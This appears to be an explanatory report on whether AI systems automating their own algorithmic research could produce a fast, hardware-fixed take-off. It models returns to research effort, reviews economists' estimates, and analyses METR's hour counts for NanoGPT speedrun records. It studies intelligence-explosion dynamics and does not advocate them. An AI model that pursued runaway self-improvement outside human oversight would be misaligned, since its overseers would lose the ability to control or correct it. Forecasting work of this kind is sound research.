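# Can better algorithms alone drive a fast AI take-off? The research effort behind past algorithmic gains

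## What an algorithm-driven take-off would be

An algorithm-driven take-off is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that they go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, while their hardware stays the same. A fast take-off would take months, or a year or two at most. Whether one could happen depends largely on how much research work each further improvement requires, and the best evidence on that is how much work people put into past improvements.

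An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to get a result. Usually several procedures give the same result, some in far fewer steps than others. If engineers find a way to train a language model to the same standard with half the computation, the same chips can train two such models in the time one used to take. Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computation on unchanged hardware, through better methods, code or data. Hardware progress is growth in the computation available, through better chips, cheaper chips or more of them.

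Suppose that AI systems take over the search for better algorithms. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many copies of an AI system at once. The company has those copies look for ways to make AI more efficient, and eventually they find an algorithm that halves the computation each copy needs. The same chips can then run twice as many copies, all looking for the next improvement, which increases the number of copies again. The company could also use the computation it has freed to train a more capable model. Either way, research output rises without the company buying more chips.

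The AI research workforce would be enormous. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has capacity for about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to one eight-hour working day. Dividing the daily capacity by that figure gives a workforce of about 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction. It also assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models do, which may well be wrong at first. Even so, the workforce would be far larger than those of the leading AI companies, which employ thousands of researchers.

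In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software, with hardware held fixed. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones would speed up research once, but an explosion requires the pace to keep rising afterwards. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements early and the remaining ones take more work.

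### Where the idea comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument includes no quantities, so it doesn't rule out each machine taking twice as long to design its successor as its own designers took to design it. The sequence of better machines would then continue forever without an explosion.

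Twenty years later, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified the loop. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Computers were doubling in speed every couple of years. If AI did the research behind those doublings, each one would double the researchers' speed and halve the time to the next. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year and the third six months, with infinitely many completed by the end of the fourth year. Ord objects that the model assumes every doubling takes the same amount of research, whereas the real trend in chips needed more and more labour and capital to continue.

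In a debate in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much effort this takes. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their blog posts from the debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Hanson expected a gradual take-off. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries and built on one another's inventions.

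*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) turned the dispute into a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The paper uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, as an illustration. A reactor's chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not come out late, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. The time each cycle takes can therefore matter as much as the return on it, and this is also true of AI research.

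Yudkowsky thought an AI's returns would be well above the threshold, partly because an AI could rewrite its own software without first building chip factories, whereas humans have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or better mental machinery. That is a reason to expect an AI's self-improvement loop to be shorter and more direct than any in human history. But it is little help in estimating how steeply the effort needed for each improvement rises. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and asked for formal return curves that historical evidence could prove wrong.

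The point about chip factories has held up well. As Chan and colleagues note, better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. Some improvements reach researchers only when the next model has finished training, which can take three months or more at a leading company, but building a chip plant takes much longer.

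### Three separate questions

Arguments about take-off often conflate three questions: whether algorithms have improved faster than hardware, whether they would keep improving if hardware stopped growing, and whether they would improve faster once AI did the research. The answer to any one of these could be yes even if the answers to the other two were no.

Algorithmic progress can be compared with several measures of hardware progress. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the computing performance an average dollar of AI chip spending buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (plausible range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The speed of individual chips has risen more slowly, by 36% a year according to Rahman's *The computational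 performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

The total amount of computation has grown much faster than either, because companies have been spending much more. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI put the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. Algorithms that need half as much computation each year are therefore improving faster than hardware's performance per dollar, but more slowly than total capacity is growing. Performance per dollar is the fairer comparison for most purposes, since it leaves out growth that comes only from bigger budgets. But total capacity limits how much researchers can experiment, so it is the relevant number for whether algorithms would keep improving on fixed hardware.

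Algorithms might not keep improving if hardware stood still, or not at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that software and hardware have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that bigger computers let researchers try ideas that previously needed too much computing power, in which case some of what looks like algorithmic progress was due to better hardware. Chan and colleagues raise a related worry about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It brings large savings in large training runs but only small ones in small runs, so it would have been much less useful if hardware had stood still.

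Past speed alone can't settle whether progress would accelerate, because that also depends on how much research effort each gain took. Suppose efficiency in some field doubled every year, faster than chips improved per dollar, while research effort doubled every six months. Each doubling of efficiency then took two doublings of effort. If AI took over the research on a fixed set of chips, each doubling of efficiency would double the workforce only once, which is less than the next doubling would require, so progress would slow down. In a second hypothetical field, efficiency doubled every four years, much more slowly than hardware improved, and effort doubled every eight. Each doubling of efficiency took only half a doubling of effort, so an automated workforce would grow by more than the next doubling required, and progress would accelerate.

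### The equation

Economists have a standard way of writing this down. It comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones on where economic growth comes from, and Epoch AI applies it to software in this form:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, for instance the amount of research work an AI can do with a given amount of computation. The term dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing it by A makes the left-hand side a proportional growth rate, such as "100% a year". E is research effort, meaning all the work that goes into the search, successful or not. The constant θ (theta) scales the growth rate but doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down.

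That depends on the two exponents. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. If β is 0, they never get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve afterwards. λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. The gain is usually less than double because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect.

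The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If effort is held constant, the equation implies that A^β rises linearly over time, with a slope proportional to E^λ. Over a long enough period, doubling research effort, E, therefore doubles efficiency, A, about r times.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort is then the stock of computation, c, times the efficiency with which AI uses it, so E = cA. Putting this into the equation gives

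(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

and everything hangs on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, A drops out and growth carries on at a constant rate. Since λ is larger than β exactly when λ/β is above 1, the threshold is r = 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which happens to cross 1 at the same point.)

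Two assumptions in this derivation are open to question. One is that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. That's nearly true by definition if A measures the cost of running an AI researcher, because halving the cost means twice as many researchers for the same money. It's less certain if A measures the cost of training one, because cheaper training gives a company better researchers for the same money, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, and call the assumption "potentially questionable". This matters because most available measurements for AI are of training costs.

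The other assumption is that thinking is the only input. AI research also needs experiments, which use chips. If a fixed stock of chips limits the number of informative experiments, doubling the number of researchers might add little, and the equation will make an explosion look easier than it is.

### A worked example

The table covers three values of β. It assumes that λ is 1, so researchers never get in each other's way, and that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes (1/2)^(λ−β) times as long as the one before it.

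| β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | about 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | about 510 years |

With β at 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6/(1 − 0.71) months, or about 20 months. The first ten, a roughly thousandfold gain in efficiency, would be complete nearly three weeks before the end of that period. With β at 1, every doubling takes six months, and the same gain takes five years. With β at 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the same gain takes centuries. Solomonoff's four-year model is the case where β is 0 and the first doubling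 takes two years.

The starting pace matters as well as r, because progress can be fast for a while without being explosive. If automation made the first doubling take a week, then even with β at 2 there would be four doublings in fifteen weeks before progress became very slow.

The value of r also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is still 2, but the difference between λ and β is only 0.2. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes nearly four years instead of 20 months. An estimate of r alone can therefore show whether progress would accelerate, but not how soon the acceleration would become dramatic.

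No real process would follow the top row of the table to its end. Efficiency can't grow without limit on a finite machine, so r must eventually drop below 1, as Chan and colleagues point out, though how much room is left before then is uncertain. In the top row, the fifth doubling also takes only six weeks and the tenth eight days. A company that needs a three-month training run for each new generation of researchers would have to shorten its runs, or find improvements that don't need them, to keep to that schedule. Ord proves that if each trip round the loop has some minimum duration, progress can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain per trip. The course Ord finds plausible is a period of acceleration, then very fast growth at a steady rate, then a plateau. That could still be a fast take-off by any ordinary standard, with a thousandfold gain in two years, for example.

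### Why past human effort is the evidence

Researchers have to estimate β and λ from cases where both the effort and the resulting gain were recorded, because the values can't be derived from theory. Humans did the work in nearly all of these cases, but an hour of equally good AI research would count the same in the equation. If chess programmers needed four times the effort for each successive doubling of efficiency, AI systems of similar skill would presumably have needed it too, because the difficulty lay in the problem.

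The simplest way to estimate r is to use a period in which efficiency and effort both grew steadily. The growth rate of A stays constant only if the rise in E^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), so r must equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson make this comparison, using the number of human researchers to measure effort, and judge that software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown. Steady growth gives only the ratio of λ to β. Estimating them separately requires a record in which effort sometimes jumped or stalled, and few fields have one.

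With this method, leaving out failed work biases r only if its share of total effort changes over time. If nine out of ten research hours have always led nowhere, leaving them out shrinks the effort figure by the same factor every year, and r stays the same. But if the share of dead ends grows as a field matures, counting only successful work will miss much of the growth in effort, and r will look too high. A true r of 0.8 could be estimated as 1.2, which would change the forecast from a fizzle to an explosion.

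It is still an assumption that estimates from human research apply to AI. A million copies of one model may duplicate each other's ideas far more than a million people with different training would, which would make λ lower than the human record suggests. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, far from the rates in the table. Human effort is an imperfect guide to an automated laboratory, but there is no direct measurement because no laboratory has yet run the whole loop without people.

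## How to count the researcher time behind a speedup, failures included

Almost nobody keeps a log of the hours that go into an algorithm. To estimate the returns to research effort, r, economists have to reconstruct the effort from records kept for other reasons, such as budgets, payrolls and author lists. Different records can give very different values of r for the same field.

### Spending divided by wages

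*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for this kind of work by comparing research effort with results across the US economy. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s.

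In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of semiconductor researchers from research spending. They added up the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If firms spent $10 million in a year when such a graduate earned $20,000, that counts as 500 researchers. For conglomerates such as IBM, which did many other kinds of research, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors.

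This method's main advantage is that it counts failures, because a research budget pays for failed projects as well as successful ones. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, if firms pay them less. But it counts spending on equipment as if it were spending on researchers. If an AI company spent $3 billion on chips for experiments and paid its researchers $300,000 a year, the chips would count as 10,000 extra researchers. That would be badly misleading for take-off, where the number of researchers would multiply but the stock of chips wouldn't.

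The result also depends on whose spending counts. The table gives four of the variants Bloom and colleagues tried. The last column is the growth rate of transistor numbers, about 35% a year, divided by the growth rate of effort.

| Spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Each firm's spending, scaled by the share of its patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.2 |
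| Broad measure, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, scaled by patents | 347-fold | 2.5 |

All four values are far above 1, so the returns to chip research were still very high even though the research became much harder. The 18-fold increase in effort, which has been cited as proof of steep diminishing returns, amounts to about four doublings in 43 years. The number of transistors doubled more than 21 times over the same period.

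The figures for the whole US economy are far less encouraging. The measure of results is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital can't explain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converts the 2020 result into an r of about 0.32. At that value, doubling productivity takes about three doublings of research effort, or nearly nine times as many researchers.

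### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Economists still disagree about how to measure research productivity. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures, which don't rise and fall together.

The most detailed attack on the chip figures comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They replace the 18-fold rise with the 8-fold variant, because so much of Intel's later research had nothing to do with semiconductors. They then suppose that half of the remaining work was on other semiconductor products, such as solar cells, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If talented people also left for software companies, and the average researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears. If ageing firms also make their researchers half as productive, the result is a fall.

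Only the step from 18 to 8 is based on data about the firms' research, and Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone really believes that the number needed was the same in 1975 and 2005. The exercise shows how uncertain the 18-fold figure is, but each of these corrections would push r for chips further above 1, so none weakens the case for high returns.

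Guzey and colleagues also object to the paper's definition of an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. This is a good objection to the paper's title, but it doesn't matter for take-off, because r is calculated from growth in efficiency and growth in effort, not from a count of ideas.

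Changes in researchers' average talent are a more serious problem. Dividing by wages corrects for a fall in ability only if pay tracks ability, and it often doesn't. Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) uses data on earnings and job changes to estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. A count of researchers would then overstate the growth of effort and make r look too low.

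Their correction raises the long-run growth rate that standard models predict by a factor of 1.85. Applying the same factor to an r of 0.32 gives about 0.6, a large change but still well below 1. The 49% figure comes from a model of how people choose careers, and other evidence for it is only suggestive. In a supplement, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report that later generations of inventors received fewer citations for their early patents, but they acknowledge that differences in experience could explain some of this. An AI workforce wouldn't be diluted in this way, since every copy of a model is equally able.

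Another reply is that growth has become harder to achieve, but not because ideas have become harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts the rise at 50% since 1977, though firms varied so much that the increase might not be real. "Breakthrough" patents, whose text resembles later patents but not earlier ones, tripled per dollar of research. Firms' growth after allowing for their patents did decline, which Asterisk blames on markets that no longer reward the most productive firms.

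Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, because changes in the law can alter how many patents firms file, and a patent for a small improvement counts as much as one for a large one. But if Fort and her co-authors are even partly right, the 0.32 for the US economy partly reflects obstacles to the widespread use of inventions. A laboratory that discovers a faster training method can use it the same week. The 0.32 is therefore a poor guide to r for algorithms, although the method used to estimate it is still useful.

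### Hours, staff, authors, papers and tests

The most direct way to measure researcher time is to ask people how long they worked. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors to a public contest in training a small language model quickly. It also asked a language model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Reported hours can include time spent on failures, and they distinguish a weekend hobby from a full-time job. But memory is unreliable, and interviewers tend to approach people who succeeded, so they will probably miss someone who tried for three months without success and left.

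Staff numbers avoid this problem, since a company employs its unsuccessful researchers too. They are most useful when everyone on the payroll works on the research being measured. At a large AI company, most employees may be selling products or running servers, and a researcher may spend only part of the week on algorithms. Staff numbers also leave out volunteers, who do much of the work on open-source software.

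Without payroll data, researchers often estimate effort by counting authors. For four software fields, Erdil and colleagues counted the different people each year with a paper on the subject in OpenAlex, a database of publications. This count includes university researchers worldwide, but it misses people at companies that don't publish, and it gives someone who contributed to one paper the same weight as someone who worked on nothing else. Author lists have also been getting longer. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) suggests that one cause may be gift authorship, the practice of naming people who contributed little or nothing. If the practice is spreading, the number of authors will grow faster than real effort, and the estimate of r will be too low.

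Papers are just as easy to count, but the number depends heavily on which kinds of paper are included. Bloom and colleagues measured effort in cancer research by counting papers. Between 1975 and 2006, publications rose 3.5-fold overall, while those on clinical trials rose 14.1-fold. For the same disease and the same improvement in survival, research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 1.2 if all publications are counted and 4.8 if only those on clinical trials are.

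Some software projects record every test of a proposed change. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day on its public testing system. Such a record is unusually complete because it includes changes that failed. But it omits the hours people spent thinking before they submitted a test, and the daily count can rise simply because more computers are available. The count therefore measures research compute (the computation spent on experiments) at least as much as human work.

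### What dead ends do to the estimate

Suppose a small field tries 20 ideas in a year, each taking half a person-year, and two succeed. The field did 10 person-years of work in total, so each success took 5 person-years if failures are included, rather than half a person-year.

An estimate based on papers is close to the lower figure, because researchers are less likely to write up failures and journals are less likely to accept them. It still includes some dead ends, since plenty of published methods never come into use. Using payrolls and research budgets instead gives something close to the higher figure. In the contest METR studied, contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

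If the ratio of total research time to the time described in papers is the same every year, counting 10 person-years instead of 1 leaves r unchanged, because a smaller θ in the growth equation absorbs the extra factor. But it does change forecasts of how long research will take. If the last two papers described 1 person-year of work, a forecast that the next two improvements will also take 1 person-year would be too low by a factor of 10. Failures therefore affect how fast an automated laboratory would progress at first, even when they don't affect whether its progress would accelerate.

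The problem arises when the share of failures changes. Suppose the field's efficiency rises eightfold, or three doublings, over the next decade. By the end, eight ideas a year succeed, but researchers have to try 320 to find them, so the success rate has dropped from 10% to 2.5%.

| Work counted | First year | Last year | Doublings of effort | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful ideas only | 1 person-year | 4 person-years | 2 | 1.5 |
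| All ideas | 10 person-years | 160 person-years | 4 | 0.75 |

We would predict that an automated version of this field would accelerate if we counted only the researcher time behind successful papers, but that it would slow down if we counted all the time researchers were paid for. The second prediction is better because AI researchers would also have to work through failures. They might abandon bad ideas sooner than people do, but we can't learn that from historical data on human researchers.

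### Where a field begins and ends

Any count of research effort has to specify whose work it includes. Erdil and colleagues point out that for a chess engine, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrow count usually grows much faster when a field is new, because it starts from almost nothing. In the table of chip research, for example, Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its own effort grew 347-fold while the industry's grew 18-fold.

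Choosing which researcher time to count is harder when a gain draws on earlier research done elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't build a single measure of effort that covered all of it. They dropped it and several other cases for this reason.

Upstream work affects r in the same way as dead ends. If it grows at the same rate as work inside the field, leaving it out doesn't change r, though much of the effort goes uncounted. If it grows at a different rate, counting it changes r. Suppose the invented field, whose effort rose from 10 to 160 person-years, draws on mathematical research that grew from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years. The combined effort only about doubled, so r is roughly 3 instead of 0.75.

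The combined count treats every mathematician as if they were working on the algorithm, which greatly overstates the effort, while the narrow count leaves out the time spent on the mathematics behind it. The narrow count suits a forecast in which AI takes over only the last step and keeps receiving ideas from outside. In a fast take-off, few such ideas would arrive, because human mathematicians wouldn't produce much in a few months. The AI systems would have to do the upstream work themselves or manage with what already existed.

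Bloom and colleagues were documenting a decline in research productivity, so they were less worried about ideas from other fields, which would make research look more productive. In a study of take-off, the same error would make take-off look more likely than it is, because a field that received more and more outside help would appear to have a higher r than its own researchers could have achieved alone.

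### Four ways to estimate r

Once there are figures for both effort and efficiency, someone still has to get r out of them. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods:

- Divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This takes a minute and needs only two averages, but it can go badly wrong when growth is uneven. For Stockfish it gave a value nearly three times as high as a fuller analysis.
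- Take logarithms, so that the growth equation becomes roughly a straight-line relationship, and fit it with ordinary linear regression. This fails if efficiency ever stands still or falls, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.
- Add randomness to the equation, so that progress can jump or slip back, and search for the values of λ and β that make the actual record most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. It works best when there is plenty of data and the randomness in the model resembles the real thing.
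- Start with a wide range of plausible values and narrow it using whatever data exist, even a single growth rate. This is the Bayesian method. It suits fields with very little data, but the answer then depends partly on the starting range. Theirs put r anywhere from 0.03 to 37.5, with 90% probability.

The US productivity series has 67 annual figures, but Erdil and colleagues calculate that they carry about as much information as three independent ones for estimating λ and β individually, because productivity and research effort rose together so smoothly. The ratio r is easier to estimate, as long as research effort was driving progress.

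They tested that assumption by comparing the full model with one in which λ is 0, so that effort has no effect on progress. If an effort measure helps explain progress, the full model should easily fit better. They warn that often no available measure passes this test. The Stockfish data passed, but the US productivity data failed (p = 0.13, where researchers usually want a value below 0.05), so the evidence behind the 0.32 barely shows that the number of researchers mattered at all.

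Research may still affect productivity. Two smooth upward curves fit many different explanations, including wrong ones. Cause and effect can also run in both directions, because people move into fields that look promising, and Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this. With algorithms, we can at least safely assume that some kind of effort drives progress, since programs don't rewrite themselves. It is much less clear which kind of effort to count, and a statistical method can't correct an estimate that counts the wrong kind.

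## The NanoGPT speedrun: hours worked per gain in training speed

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan founded in May 2024, is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. All contestants use a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach the same standard on the same data, so a faster time has to come from a better method or better code. The contest therefore isolates algorithmic progress unusually well.

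The model has roughly 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants train it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its loss falls to 3.28 on passages set aside for testing. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between about 27 equally likely tokens.

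The original code took about 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, made little progress until July, and then cut the time by another 20% by the autumn. By April 2026 they had set 82 records and reduced the time to just under 1.4 minutes, making training about 33 times as fast as at the start. The code for every record is public, usually with a discussion of how it works, but nobody tracked the hours contestants worked.

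### METR's estimate of the work

In July 2026, METR tried to reconstruct those hours. It first interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records between them, and asked how long they had spent on six of those 25. The table gives their answers, with brief descriptions of the records based on the list in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026).

| Record | Main change | Cut in time | Hours (range) | Hours per 1% |
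|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Mixing part of each token's representation into the next one's | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 |
| 38 | A new matrix calculation, taken from a paper | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 |
| 43 | A more selective rule for shrinking parameters | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 |
| 46 | Processing more text per step as training goes on | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 |
| 53 | Training the model to predict several tokens ahead | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 |
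| 58 | A new way for the model to relate tokens to one another | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 |
| All six | | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The cost of a 1% gain varied about 14-fold between these records, so only the average is of much use.

For the other records, METR had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate how long a single experienced engineer would have needed for the research, programming and experiments. The model based its estimates on the code changes, discussions and timing logs for each record. METR warned it that the path to finished code looks clearer in hindsight, and that a five-line change might have taken weeks. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% gain.

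For the six records in the table, the judge's estimates added up to about 37% fewer hours than the contributors' own. METR therefore multiplied all of the judge's estimates by 1.58, which made the two totals match. This raised the estimate for each 1% gain since January 2025 to about 16 hours. The estimate for the whole contest was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

The correction depends on six records by two people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone means a 1% gain could have taken anywhere from 11 to 26 hours. The judge was also poor at telling hard records from easy ones. It estimated about 7 hours for record 46, but the contributor had spent 40, mostly on reading and running experiments before submitting a small change. METR describes the judge's figures as "very speculative".

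### From hours to person-years

Contestants need about 69 successive 1% cuts in training time to double training speed, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is about 0.5. At 16 hours per cut, a doubling takes about 1,100 hours, or 0.55 person-years. The confidence interval for the correction gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 person-years.

By the same estimate, the whole contest took about 0.8 person-years. It doubled training speed five times, which should have taken nearly three person-years, but the total was lower because the early gains took very little work. By record 19, in January 2025, contestants had made training about 14 times as fast with only about 330 hours of work, or little more than an hour for each 1% gain. They then needed about 1,300 hours to make it another 2.3 times as fast.

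Most of the early records used techniques that other people had already developed. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where the main idea came from. Contestants had imported some ideas directly from a paper or software library, adapted others from existing work, and invented the rest during the contest. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3 times as fast, and invented ideas 1.6 times as fast. Together, these factors multiply to roughly the total speedup at that point, and invented ideas account for less than one of its five doublings.

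Record 12 took contestants little work but cut training time by about 30%, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for running one part of the model efficiently. The tool was sophisticated, but the contest's 1,650 hours don't include its developers' time.

METR estimates that a 1% gain in training speed took about 2 hours of work when the idea was imported and about eight times as much when it was invented. A take-off would depend mainly on how much work it takes to invent new ideas. AI researchers could start by searching the literature for methods that people had overlooked, but this would help only until they had tried the good ones, and the leading companies have presumably adopted many of those already.

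The distinction is less clear for individual records. Three of the six in the table drew on outside papers, and METR found that those three had broadly similar gains per hour to the others. Someone who imports an idea can still spend days getting it to work. The contributor behind record 38 had to read very little but spent almost all the time on tuning, most of which brought no benefit.

### Work missing from the total

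Even as an estimate of the work done inside the contest, 1,650 hours is probably too low, because it leaves out failed projects that never led to a record. The hours that the two contributors reported to METR do include failures on the way to a record, which took up most of their time. For record 58, one contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and only one worked.

The hours reported for each record also exclude general thinking. One contributor reported spending about 500 further hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas that didn't belong to any one record. (METR's summary gives this as "several days", which is hard to reconcile with 500 hours.) That adds about 28 hours to each of the contributor's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the records in the table. If every record since January 2025 took as much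 background work, a 1% gain in training speed would take about 37 hours instead of 16, and a doubling would take about 1.3 person-years.

The total also leaves out people who tried to set a record and never did. METR takes it as some evidence against a large pool of uncounted people that 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speedup. That isn't very strong evidence, because the 38 include only people who succeeded at least once. For example, the list of records would look the same whether a dozen people spent the slow months of early 2025 on ideas that went nowhere or almost nobody was working at all.

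### Did the gains get harder to find?

After January 2025, training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5, and METR found that each 1% gain took about as much work at the end of this period as at the beginning. That means β in the growth equation is close to 0, as in Solomonoff's four-year model. If that were true in general, r would be very large and a fully automated version of the contest would keep accelerating.

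METR calls the result surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The evidence covers only about one doubling of speed. If β had been 1, the hours needed for a 1% gain would have doubled over the period, say from 11 to 22. If it had been 0.5, they would have risen by 41%. An increase of that size could easily go unnoticed because the judge worked mainly from finished code, which might look no different even if the later records had taken twice as many failed attempts. Multiplying every estimate by 1.58 doesn't correct for this, since it raises the estimates for early and late records by the same proportion.

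The interviews are better evidence, and they point to a β above 0. Neither contributor found that records took less time as they gained experience. Their tools and intuitions had improved, and one had built a system for running experiments quickly, but the remaining ideas were harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If their skills had stayed the same, each gain would presumably have taken longer. AI coding tools were also improving quickly in this period, which could have hidden some of the growing difficulty.

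From January 2025 to April 2026, the time fell steadily, with no record cutting it by more than 8%. Larger gains came later in 2026. Brunborg lists a record that combined several changes to cut the time by 41%, from 67.6 seconds to 39.9. In October, Brunborg described a method that cut the time to 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional improvement than all the previous ones since the start of 2025 combined.

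Brunborg's method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100 chips did the training. These processors build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens tend to follow each short sequence of words. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. It can then predict a phrase from the table even if that phrase never appeared in training.

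This single idea made training about six times as fast. At 16 hours per 1% gain, a speedup of that size would have taken about 2,800 hours, or 1.4 person-years, which is more than METR's estimate for the first 82 records combined. METR had warned that its approach works best when progress is regular, and that occasional breakthroughs make returns much harder to measure. An estimate of β based on dozens of small improvements can't be used to predict a breakthrough like this one.

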